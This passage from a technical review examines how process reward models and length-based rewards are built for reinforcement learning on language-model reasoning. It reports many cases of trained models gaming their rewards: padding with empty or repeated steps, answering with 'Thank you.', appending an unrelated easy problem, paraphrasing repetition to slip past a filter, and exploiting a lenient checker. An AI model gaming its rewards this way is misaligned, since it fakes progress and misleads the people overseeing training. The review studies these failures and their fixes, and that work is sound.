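Meanwhile, responses became much longer and contained many more steps. In one example, the task is to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The model's first five steps are "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". These name the stages of a solution without carrying out any of them, yet the PRM scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. Towards the end, the steps shrink to an emoji (0.20) and the single words "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13). The whole response had a return of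 146.42. Since a correct answer adds 5 and each step adds at most 1, the response must have had well over a hundred steps.

### Why the sum has no upper limit

The PRM overrated the opening steps but gave the last ones low scores. The product of the eight scores quoted above is about 0.0025, which would put the response near the bottom of any ranking, but their sum is 5.23, more than the reward for a correct answer.

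Step scores lie between 0 and 1, so an extra step can never raise their product or lower their sum. With a sum, a worthless step that scores 0.12 still adds 0.12 to the total, and 42 such steps add more than a correct answer does. If additional steps score *s* on average, *n* of them add *n* × *s*, and only the maximum response length limits *n*. Giving the step scores a smaller weight raises the number of steps needed to outweigh a correct answer, but the sum still grows with every step.

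The usual labels mark many useless steps as good. Better labels would help only partly. A PRM that scored useless steps at exactly 0 would remove the incentive to write them, but a trained model rarely outputs exactly 0.

Gao and colleagues confirmed the problem on artificial examples. They took a solution to a word problem about baseball cards and either repeated one of its middle steps or appended lines such as "Step done." Both changes raised the summed score far above the original's.

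Several common remedies did not fix the problem. If a constant is subtracted for each step, every step that scores above the constant still adds to the sum. Dividing each score by the number of steps turns the sum into an average, but copies of a high-scoring line raise that average, so repeating the last sentence often enough gave a higher return than the original solution. Normalising the step scores, as earlier work had done, only delayed the fall in accuracy until the third epoch. Normalised scores can be negative, but any step that scores above the mean still adds to the total.

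### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, each of which puts an upper limit on the total. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step score and caps the result at zero:

*step reward* = min(*step score* − η, 0)

With an illustrative threshold of 0.9, steps scoring 0.98 and 0.93 both get a reward of 0, a step scoring 0.85 gets −0.05, and the word "ready" gets −0.78. No step can earn a positive reward, so a solution can get at most the 5 for a correct answer, and padding can't raise its total. But Clip has its own bias toward solutions with fewer steps, because each step risks a penalty.

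Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next step's. For a solution with *K* steps and scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the reward for step *k* is

*step reward* = *s*ₖ − *s*ₖ₊₁

up to step *K* − 2. Step *K* − 1 keeps its full score, and the last step gets no step reward, because the success reward already covers it. The table works through a solution with five steps, leaving out the success reward.

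| Step | PRM score | Delta reward | Sum from this step to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

When the rewards are added up, each intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

(*s*₁ − *s*₂) + (*s*₂ − *s*₃) + (*s*₃ − *s*₄) + *s*₄ = *s*₁

The total therefore equals the first step's score, however many steps follow, and it can't exceed 1. The same cancellation occurs when the sum starts at any later step, so the last column matches the PRM scores in every row except the final one.

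The individual rewards can look perverse. Step 2 gets 0.30 because the next step scores lower. Liu and colleagues describe Delta as emphasising incremental progress, but the formula gives a negative reward when the next step is an improvement. However, PPO acts on the return, which for each step is its own score plus the success reward. The scores of later steps cancel out, so a model can no longer increase the return of earlier steps by adding more steps.

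Delta still doesn't distinguish a useful step from a useless one with the same score. If restating the question scored 0.98 and a necessary but risky substitution scored 0.80, Delta would favour the restatement. Applying Clip first reduces this problem, because all steps above the threshold then count the same. This may be why the combination had the best greedy accuracy, although Gao and colleagues did not test that explanation.

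### How much the repaired scores add

With both repairs, greedy accuracy was 31.44%, compared with 30.58% for the success reward alone. The difference of 0.86 points is 43 of the 5,000 test problems. Each score has a sampling error of about 0.65 points, so this result alone is not enough to show that step scores help. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other models.

| Model | Greedy, success alone | Greedy, with Clip and Delta | Sampled, success alone | Sampled, with Clip and Delta |
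|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.58 | 31.44 | 27.05 | 28.20 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.26 | 70.94 | 66.29 | 68.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.34 | 76.78 | 74.22 | 74.63 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.14 | 60.54 | 56.39 | 58.17 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 76.42 | 76.00 | 73.12 | 74.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.16 | 83.38 | 79.95 | 81.22 |

The average gain is about 0.4 points for greedy accuracy and 1.2 for sampled accuracy. Sampled accuracy rose in all six cases, so the effect is probably real, but most of the improvement over the untrained models came from the success reward. The largest improvement was 28.46 points, in the sampled accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the success reward alone accounted for 27.19 of them. Much of that improvement came from correcting the untrained model's tendency to produce strange characters when sampled. To gain the extra point or so, a developer has to sample eight completions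 for every step in the PRM's training data, train the PRM and run it on every rollout.

### DeepSeek's reasons for leaving process reward models out

Three months later, *DeepSeek-R1* listed PRMs among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts. The company knew the method well, since several of Math-Shepherd's co-authors worked there and Wang had contributed to Math-Shepherd as an intern there.

DeepSeek first objects that fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. The last objection is the reward hacking mentioned earlier, which DeepSeek calls inevitable with a learned PRM. Retraining the PRM in response takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for reranking finished responses and guiding a search, but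 considered the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation. It added that its failure did not mean the approach could not work.

The objections about steps are especially strong for long chains of thought. Gao and colleagues' models wrote short solutions in separate steps, but R1-Zero often stopped, reconsidered and went back, so a chain of thought could contain both a mistake and its correction. PRM800K's labellers stopped at the first mistake, so a PRM trained on such labels has little basis for recognising when a model corrects itself.

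DeepSeek's claim that hacking is inevitable goes further than Gao and colleagues' evidence. Their model exploited the sum, and a small change to the formula stopped it without retraining the PRM. DeepSeek does not cite their experiments or report its own measurements for PRMs. It cites a 2022 study of reward model overoptimisation by a different Gao, with Schulman and Hilton. However, R1's training was far larger than Gao and colleagues' runs, which gave the model more opportunity to find other weaknesses.

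Liu and colleagues, whose survey includes work up to 2026, find that PRMs generally beat ORMs at selecting solutions, but their value in reinforcement learning is disputed. Studies in favour include Math-Shepherd and PURE, which scores a solution by its worst step. On the other side, a theoretical analysis found that outcome labels can be as statistically efficient as step labels, given enough coverage of possible solutions. The survey also cites recent experiments in PAPO, where training with GRPO on PRM scores alone ended in reward hacking and collapse. Multiplying the PRM score by the outcome score gave only marginal and inconsistent gains over the outcome score alone. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether PRMs are fundamentally limited in reinforcement learning or developers have yet to find the right way to use them.

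## Scoring a solution by its worst step, and the exploits that remained

Developers who use a PRM to pick the best of many finished solutions often rank each one by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can spoil the answer. In reinforcement learning, they usually add the scores up instead. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, April 2025) identifies this mismatch as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Its method, PURE, sets the value of a solution to the minimum of its step scores. With PURE, training lasted much longer before the model exploited the PRM, but the model eventually did so in every run that used step scores as the only reward.

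### How the minimum assigns credit

Under PURE, the worst step sets the return for itself and every step before it, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get a return of zero.

Cheng and colleagues kept the usual code, which adds up rewards, and transformed the scores that go into it:

*transformed reward* = *weight* × *step score*

*weight* = exp(−*step score*/*T*) / *sum of* exp(−*score*/*T*) *over all steps*

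The weights add up to 1, and the lowest scores get the largest weights. As the temperature *T* approaches 0, the worst step gets all the weight and the returns match the exact minimum. Cheng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1. Both 0.01 and 1.0 gave worse accuracy.

Their PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. The table shows a worked example for an invented solution with a sensible plan, a wrong calculation and a conclusion. The example uses a temperature of 0.1, and its values are from before any baseline is subtracted.

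| Step | PRM score | Return with the sum | Weight | Transformed reward | Return with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Conclusion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When a solution with a wrong calculation fails, training with the sum of step rewards still encourages its plan and conclusion, while training with PURE discourages the plan as much as the calculation.

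Cheng and colleagues show the same contrast in a real rollout of nine steps, three of planning and six of solving. With the sum, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the solving steps all had negative returns, including one that the PRM had scored at 0.90. A model trained on such returns learns to plan but not to solve. With PURE, all nine returns were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

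Like Clip and Delta, PURE limits the total reward. The transformed rewards add up to a weighted average of the step scores, which can't exceed the highest score however many steps there are. An exact minimum also never rises when the model adds a step. This removes the reward for padding but, as with Clip, favours solutions with fewer steps.

### Training with and without checked answers

Cheng and colleagues made their PRM by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step, where the previous best was 56.5. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. Some runs used only the PRM's step scores, and others used only a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The combined runs used step scores on every problem and added the correct-answer reward on a random tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on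 five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Step scores alone | Checked answers alone | Step scores and a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

These results all come from scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step. With summed step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, even when the reward included checked answers. By training step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

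The runs that used the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 training steps and reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps needed with checked answers alone. But with step scores alone, reward hacking began at about training step 270. Cheng and colleagues detected this by recording whether the answers were correct, without using that information in training. Correctness fell sharply while the reward from the PRM rose. The table shows each run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect the later decline. The combined run avoided this hacking and trained about as stably as the run with checked answers alone.

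Nearly all of the 5-point advantage on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The combined run solved 82.5% of them, compared with 60.0% for checked answers alone. On the other four benchmarks, the combined run averaged 46.0 and checked answers alone averaged 45.3. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence that the step scores helped, because its gain of 3.8 points is spread over four of the five benchmarks.

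### Plans, giant steps and empty replies

Cheng and colleagues describe three exploits, each with a different cause. One of them, thinking without solving, came from summing the step rewards. In one example, a model asked to evaluate a sum of three trigonometric fractions wrote seven steps with headings. The steps named suitable identities and ended with adding up the results, but the model never calculated anything. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the PRM scored such steps highly, and summing the rewards widened the gap between them and the riskier steps of an actual solution.

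The baseline in an early version of PURE led the model to write giant steps. For every step in a solution, PURE subtracted the average step reward of the other rollouts. Suppose this average is 0.3 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.9. After the subtraction, a solution with one step ends up with 0.6, and a solution with three steps ends up with 0. The software started a new step at each blank line, so the model stopped writing blank lines. In one example, it works through a triangle problem in a single long step and gets the wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by spreading the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum response length, which is the same for every response.

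The third exploit was to write almost nothing. The model answered mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the response empty. The PRM gave these replies high scores because it scores each step using only the question and the steps so far, so the missing solution didn't lower the score. Taking the minimum step score doesn't help, because a reply with one harmless step has no bad step to lower it. Every run that used step scores alone ended this way if it went on long enough. Rewarding checked answers fixes the problem directly, because these replies don't contain the correct answer.

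### Repetition in correct answers

Training could still collapse in another way when answers were checked. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for checked answers and for individual steps, and doubled the step rewards. For the first 360 steps of training, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, without visible harm. At step 361, some responses the checker had marked correct were also highly repetitive and reached the length limit. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had collapsed.

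The checker compares only the final answer, so it rewarded the repetition along with the answer. The PRM also failed to detect the repetition, because its training data contained nothing similar. Cheng and colleagues then tried giving these responses a reward of 0, using a program that measured repetition by looking for identical stretches of text. The model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program couldn't detect, and training still collapsed.

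### Verifiers that write out their judgement

Cheng and colleagues suggested that generative PRMs, which write their judgement as text instead of outputting a number, might catch both empty replies and repetition. In December 2025, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues trained such models in *ScalePRM* and used them as the source of reward.

Rahman and colleagues made the training labels without using the correct answers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. These labels agreed with the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A PRM trained on them scored 67.5 on ProcessBench. A PRM trained on labels from a checker that had seen the correct answer scored slightly lower, at 66.4. They explain that knowing the answer biases the checker toward passing faulty steps in solutions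 that end correctly.

The best PRM for reinforcement learning writes an explanation for each step before judging it, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. In the simplest set-up, the reward is 1 if the verdict is favourable and the response has a valid format, and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking its answers. With 16 answers sampled per problem, the scores were 45.2% and 41.4%.

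This is a strong result for training without checked answers, but weaker evidence for step-level rewards. The reward depends only on the final verdict, so it is closer to an outcome reward from a careful judge. The judge has 14 billion parameters and learned from labels made by a larger model, so some of the gain may come from the stronger models' knowledge of mathematics.

Without the format requirement, the model learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one example, the model had to find how many minutes a walk takes. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and the PRM gave the response a perfect score. Training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on the benchmarks fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one answer tag and one box, with no text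 after the answer.

#### More steps, or only one

Rahman and colleagues also tried using the judgements of individual steps. One reward mixed them with the verdict:

*reward* = 0.4 × (*correct steps* / *all steps*) + 0.6 × *verdict*

The model responded by splitting its work into smaller steps. At training step 80, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. At training step 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same correct answer, with separate lines for restating the notation and for each small piece of algebra. This reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four reward formulas tested.

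Easy steps dilute errors when step scores are averaged. If the PRM rejects two steps in both the short solution and the long one, the share of correct steps is 17/19 (0.89) in the short solution and 37/39 (0.95) in the long one. The long solution's reward is only 0.02 higher, but GRPO can magnify this difference when every solution in a group gets the same verdict.

Another formula, Selective Advantage, computes the advantage from the verdict, then removes it from correct steps in failed solutions and wrong steps in successful ones. It had the best accuracy on three benchmarks, 44.0% compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, solutions kept getting longer. The PRM found few errors in very long solutions, so the formula had little to remove.

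A formula from earlier work had the opposite effect, leading the model to put its entire solution inside one pair of step tags. The formula gives each correct step a reward of 1 divided by the number of steps, and each wrong step the negative of that amount. Each step in a solution with ten correct steps earns 0.1, while a correct solution written as one step earns 1. Because the formula standardises rewards across all the steps in a group, a step worth 1 gets a higher advantage than steps worth 0.1. The PRM still tried to divide the single step into parts, but it usually marked the first part correct, so the model kept getting positive advantages.

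Rahman and colleagues present step penalties as the remedy for both problems but give no formula. A penalty would have to discourage splitting steps in one case and merging them in the other, so the right penalty depends on how the reward counts steps. A reward based only on the verdict and the format requirement avoids both problems.

### Step scores as a filter

Several methods base the reward on the answer checker and use the PRM in a smaller role. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose which rollouts to train on, because correct answers often come from bad reasoning. Anthropic's model Claude found flaws in 26% of the correct responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training.

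Their method, PROF, samples eight rollouts per question and trains on four of them, keeping the numbers of correct and wrong rollouts as even as possible. It keeps the correct rollouts with the highest average step scores, but ranks those with only one step, or with 30 or more, last. Among the wrong rollouts, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest scores. GRPO then computes advantages from correctness alone.

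For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained models on a blended reward, which adds the average step score to the outcome reward with a weight of 0.8. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO | Blended reward | PROF, wrong rollouts kept at random | PROF, both groups ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
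| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

With the blended reward, response length grew uncontrollably because wordy, repetitive steps raised the average step score. PROF used the same PRM without this problem. Its gains over GRPO are modest, and in this table GRPO sampled only four rollouts per question. PROF was still ahead in a separate comparison with equal compute.

PROF also improved reasoning slightly more than GRPO did. Claude found flaws in about 26% of correct responses before training, 8% after training with GRPO and 6% after training with PROF, so most of the improvement was common to both methods.

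For filtering, the average step score worked better (51.7) than PURE's minimum (50.9) or the sum (50.6). Ye and colleagues suggest that the minimum is too sensitive to a single badly judged step. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' findings, because filters and rewards have different weaknesses. A model trained to raise its average step score can easily inflate it, as the blended reward showed. PROF encourages this less, because a correct rollout that passes the filter gets no extra reward for a higher score.

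When Ye and colleagues sampled more rollouts but still kept four, accuracy rose at first and then fell, which they attribute partly to reward hacking. Accuracy held up longer when the PRM ranked only the correct rollouts.

### Reasoning scores for correct programs only

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, do put a reasoning score into the reward, but only for programs that pass every test:

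*reward* = *format* + *correct* + *correct* × *reasoning score*

The first two terms are 0 or 1, and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. A wrong program gets no reward for reasoning that looks good. The reasoning score comes from a reward model trained to tell improved versions of a chain of thought from deliberately degraded ones. This model scores the reasoning as a whole, so splitting or merging steps does not automatically raise the score.

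Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4% on coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training without the reasoning score and 57.4% with it. In a later version of the paper, Fan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 51.5% on three mathematics benchmarks with the reasoning score and 48.0% without it.

The later version also tests applying the reasoning score to every program. The score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps, while coding accuracy stagnated. Multiplying the score by the share of tests passed worked better than adding it directly, but worse than requiring all tests to pass.

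Fan and colleagues see an advantage in the reasoning score providing a training signal even when every program in a group is correct. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in such a group a difference of 0.02 between reasoning scores can count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong program, even if the reward model scored the reasoning wrongly. In their runs, the reasoning score rose gradually and accuracy improved with it, so this risk did not become a visible problem.

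### Step rewards derived from outcomes

A PRM can also learn from final answers alone. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) defines the reward for a whole response as a log-likelihood ratio:

*outcome score* = log (*probability under the reward model* / *probability under a reference model*)

The reward model is a language model trained to give correct responses a high score and wrong ones a low score. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term per token. Adding the terms within a step gives a score for that step without any step labels. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, that token contributes log(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69. Training the reward model on Math-Shepherd's step labels as well brought no further improvement.

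*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) uses these scores in a method called PRIME. After each batch of rollouts, PRIME checks the answers and updates the reward model on the results. These updates correct the reward model when high-scoring responses turn out to be wrong. A fixed PRM would leave those errors for the model being trained to exploit. In their survey of post-training methods, Wang and colleagues note that PRIME adds the step-level returns to the outcome reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

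PRIME adds up its step rewards, like the method that failed for Gao and colleagues. But in PRIME the total is the outcome score, which the reward model is trained to match to correctness, so an extra step doesn't automatically raise the total.

Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME improved average benchmark performance by 15.1% over the same model after supervised fine-tuning. That figure includes any gain the outcome reward would have produced alone. Other researchers' comparisons suggest that the step rewards added little. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the PRIME model averaged 48.9%, and their own model, trained only on checked answers, averaged 48.3%. Rahman and colleagues list 43.6% for the PRIME model and 43.9% for training on checked answers. The models had different training data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the step rewards.

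### What still needs ground truth

PROF and PRIME need a correct answer for every training problem, and Posterior-GRPO needs tests for every program. *GRPO-VPS* has no learned reward model, but it also needs the correct answer, because it measures the probability the model assigns to that answer at successive points in its reasoning.

PURE's combined runs relied on ground truth for more than the roughly 800 problems whose answers they used directly. The PRM was trained on PRM800K, whose labellers knew the correct answers and covered nearly all of MATH. The runs' training problems also came from MATH, so the PRM had almost certainly seen labelled solutions to most of them.

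ScalePRM comes closest to doing without correct answers, since neither its labels nor its rewards use them. Its reinforcement learning also used different problems from its PRM training. However, the votes have to go through a trained PRM rather than serve directly as the reward. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded the model directly for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 solutions, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time, and training collapsed after 150 steps. They also needed benchmarks with known answers to notice that a model with a perfect training reward was solving almost no problems.

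In programming, a compiler can check parts of a response without a reference solution. *BoT-GRPO* (2026), which uses PURE as one of its baselines, penalises individual lines based on compiler messages, a code-style checker and a language-model judge. A program can compile and still do the wrong thing, so these signals only supplement tests.

All these uses of ground truth also depend on the checker being right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models with GRPO against a checker that accepted some wrong answers. The checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five runs, each using only 320 sampled responses.

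## Target lengths and token limits, and the padding and truncation they cause

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't control the length of responses, even if the answer checker is perfect. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The responses grew until many of them hit the limit of 14,336 tokens, and accuracy eventually fell to almost zero. A response that hits the limit usually stops before it states an answer, so it gets no reward. Many developers therefore include a target or maximum length in the reward, but this can lead models to pad responses to reach the target or answer too soon to stay under the maximum.

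### The cosine reward

Yeo and colleagues wanted every correct answer to score above every wrong one, and short correct answers to score above long ones. For wrong answers they reversed the order, so that the model would think longer about problems it could not yet solve. Their cosine reward moves smoothly from a start value at length zero to an end value at the maximum length:

*reward* = *end* + ½ × (*start* − *end*) × (1 + cos(π × *length* / *maximum*))

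The start and end values are 2 and 1 for correct answers, and −10 and 0 for wrong answers. Any response that reaches the maximum length gets −10.

| Length as a share of the maximum | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% | −10.00 | −10.00 |

Lengthening a very short response to just under the maximum lowers the reward by 1 if the answer is correct and raises it by 10 if the answer is wrong. If the extra text does not change the model's chance of being right, padding therefore raises the expected reward whenever that chance is below 10/11, or about 91%. Only the risk of reaching the maximum discourages padding.

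The cosine reward stabilised response length and training accuracy. But with enough training, the model lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used "alternatively" less often, a rough sign that it was trying fewer approaches. Yeo and colleagues found that the pressure to write longer responses was strongest when training accuracy was low, as expected from the arithmetic.

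They added a repetition penalty of 0.05 for every token in a run of 40 tokens that had already appeared in the response. PPO let them apply the penalty to the repeated tokens themselves. They also discounted it, so it fell mainly on the text just before the repetition, while the reward for the answer reached the whole response. The penalty shortened responses and improved benchmark scores. However, a filter for identical text would miss paraphrased repetition, and the model in Cheng and colleagues' experiment learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms.

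Simpler rewards for length led to similar exploits. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) added the response's share of the maximum length to the correctness reward, and models exploited it. *Chart-RVR* (2025), on reading charts, rewarded long reasoning, which sometimes produced blank lines and repetition. Its developers switched to a stepped reward that gave half its value at 100 tokens and the rest at a higher threshold, but gave nothing for responses with more than five consecutive line breaks. In *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical model trained with the cosine reward wrote gradually longer responses, which the paper describes as a sign of more thorough reasoning, though padding would also make responses longer.

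### L1 and lengths named in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. Each prompt ends with an instruction such as "Think for 1024 tokens", and the first version of the reward falls with the distance from that target:

*exact reward* = *correct* − α × |*target* − *length*|

Here *correct* is 1 or 0, and α is 0.0003. The second version treats the number as a maximum:

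*maximum reward* = *correct* × clip(α × (*target* − *length*) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. The table compares the two for a target of 3,600 tokens and a problem that takes 1,000 tokens to solve, using the same α for both.

| Response | Exact reward | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Correct, padded to 3,600 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
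| Correct, 4,600 tokens | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.78 | 0.00 |
| Wrong, padded to 3,600 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The exact reward increases when the model pads a short response toward the target length, whether or not the answer is right. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that it encourages the model to reach the target even when fewer tokens would do. The maximum reward increases when the model uses fewer tokens, but only if the answer is correct. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) also argues for a one-sided limit, because a model can fill an exact target with repetition.

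Aggarwal and Welleck started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained it with the exact reward for 700 steps, drawing targets at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens, and then with the maximum reward for another 120 steps. On mathematics problems, the exact version's average response length came within about 3% of the target. The root-mean-square error for individual responses was larger, at 18%, because overshoots and undershoots cancel in the average.

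The exact version therefore used about as many tokens on easy problems as on hard ones, but its longer responses were not gibberish. Words that signal checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones. The maximum version sometimes used half as many tokens as the exact version and was slightly more accurate overall.

Each doubling of the length budget raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. The table gives results on two years of the AIME competition.

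| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, trained with up to 24,000 tokens | 40.2 | 27.3 |
| DeepScaleR, trained further with up to 4,000 tokens | 32.1 | 25.4 |
| L1, exact | 24.8 | 22.5 |
| L1, exact, 1,024 tokens requested | 10.2 | 12.3 |
| L1, maximum | 27.3 | 21.5 |
| L1, maximum, 1,024 tokens requested | 16.3 | 11.9 |

Short budgets worked better on easier problems. On MATH, the maximum version solved 78.3% of problems with an average of 541 tokens.

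One of the paper's examples shows how a small token budget can reduce accuracy. The task is to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. When asked for 512 tokens, the model added 104,976 and 186,624, got 391,600 instead of 291,600, and answered 625.6. When asked for 3,600, it added correctly, checked the square root and gave the right answer, 540.

The Korean company Naver also used the method to train a commercial model, with about 300 steps of the exact reward and 100 of the maximum reward, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025).

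### Responses cut off at the limit

Every training run limits the length of responses, even if its reward doesn't depend on length. Developers often give truncated rollouts the same reward as wrong answers, or a lower one. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that this adds noise to the reward, because it can penalize sound reasoning just for being long.

The paper tests two remedies. The first leaves truncated rollouts out of the loss, so they neither encourage nor discourage anything. The second adds a penalty that grows linearly over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit of 20,480:

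*penalty* = (16,384 − *length*) / 4,096

Responses of up to 16,384 tokens get no length penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows to −1 at the token limit and stays there for anything longer. It is added to a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets 0.5 in total. A correct answer at the limit gets 0, which is still more than the −1 a short wrong answer gets.

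ByteDance's first GRPO run with Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on AIME 2024. Excluding truncated rollouts raised the score to 36%, a change to the clipping raised it to 38%, and the linear length penalty raised it to 41%. The team added these changes one after another, so the gain from each may depend on the order. Excluding truncated rollouts also removes the pressure to finish within the token limit, and the linear penalty restores some of it.

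### Truncation as the length penalty

A developer can also use truncation to shorten responses. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 only if a correct answer appeared within the limit. They stated the limit in the prompt and lowered it in stages from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. After each stage, they continued from the checkpoint with the shortest responses, excluding any that had lost more than a tenth of the original accuracy on older AIME problems.

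Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, kept the limit at 4,000 tokens and changed the training algorithm. At the start of training, all 16 rollouts failed for nearly half of the questions, mostly because of truncation. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy on AIME kept falling. The team at NVIDIA made three changes:

- They divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as Mistral had done.
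- They loosened the upper clip, which had been holding back rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
- They replaced questions whose rollouts all succeeded or all failed.

The table compares both methods on AIME 2024. Evaluation allowed about 32,000 tokens, so the models could exceed their training limits.

| Starting model | Method | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
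|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ThinkPrune | 15,484 | 5,631 | 29.4 | 27.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | ThinkPrune | 9,463 | 5,301 | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| QwQ-32B | ThinkPrune | 13,822 | 7,631 | 78.8 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DLER | 16,916 | 3,551 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DLER | 13,241 | 3,230 | 55.4 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | DLER, 6,000-token limit | 9,899 | 3,867 | 66.4 | 63.5 |

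DLER shortened the 7B model's responses by three quarters without losing accuracy. But the distilled DeepSeek models had not gone through reinforcement learning until then, so their new scores also include any gains from it. DeepScaleR was trained from the same 1.5B model as DLER, using reinforcement learning on the dataset that DLER later used, but with far longer responses. It scores 40.3%, compared with DLER's 34.4%. The short limit may therefore have reduced accuracy, even though a comparison with the original model doesn't show it. DeepScaleR and QwQ, which had already been through reinforcement learning, lost 4 and 6 points under ThinkPrune.

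Lowering the limit in stages gave the two small models shorter responses and slightly higher average accuracy than dropping it directly to 2,000 tokens. It did not help QwQ. On AIME, QwQ's responses could shrink from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply when they became shorter than that.

Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters more than the shape of the penalty. When they used their algorithm with other length rewards on one starting model, including L1's maximum reward, the results only traded accuracy against length. The Nemotron model still lost accuracy on AIME, so the algorithm does not always prevent a decline. They attribute this loss to the public training data. They recovered the accuracy by merging part of the trained model's changes into the original model, which raised the length to 5,013 tokens.

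### How a limit rewards answering early

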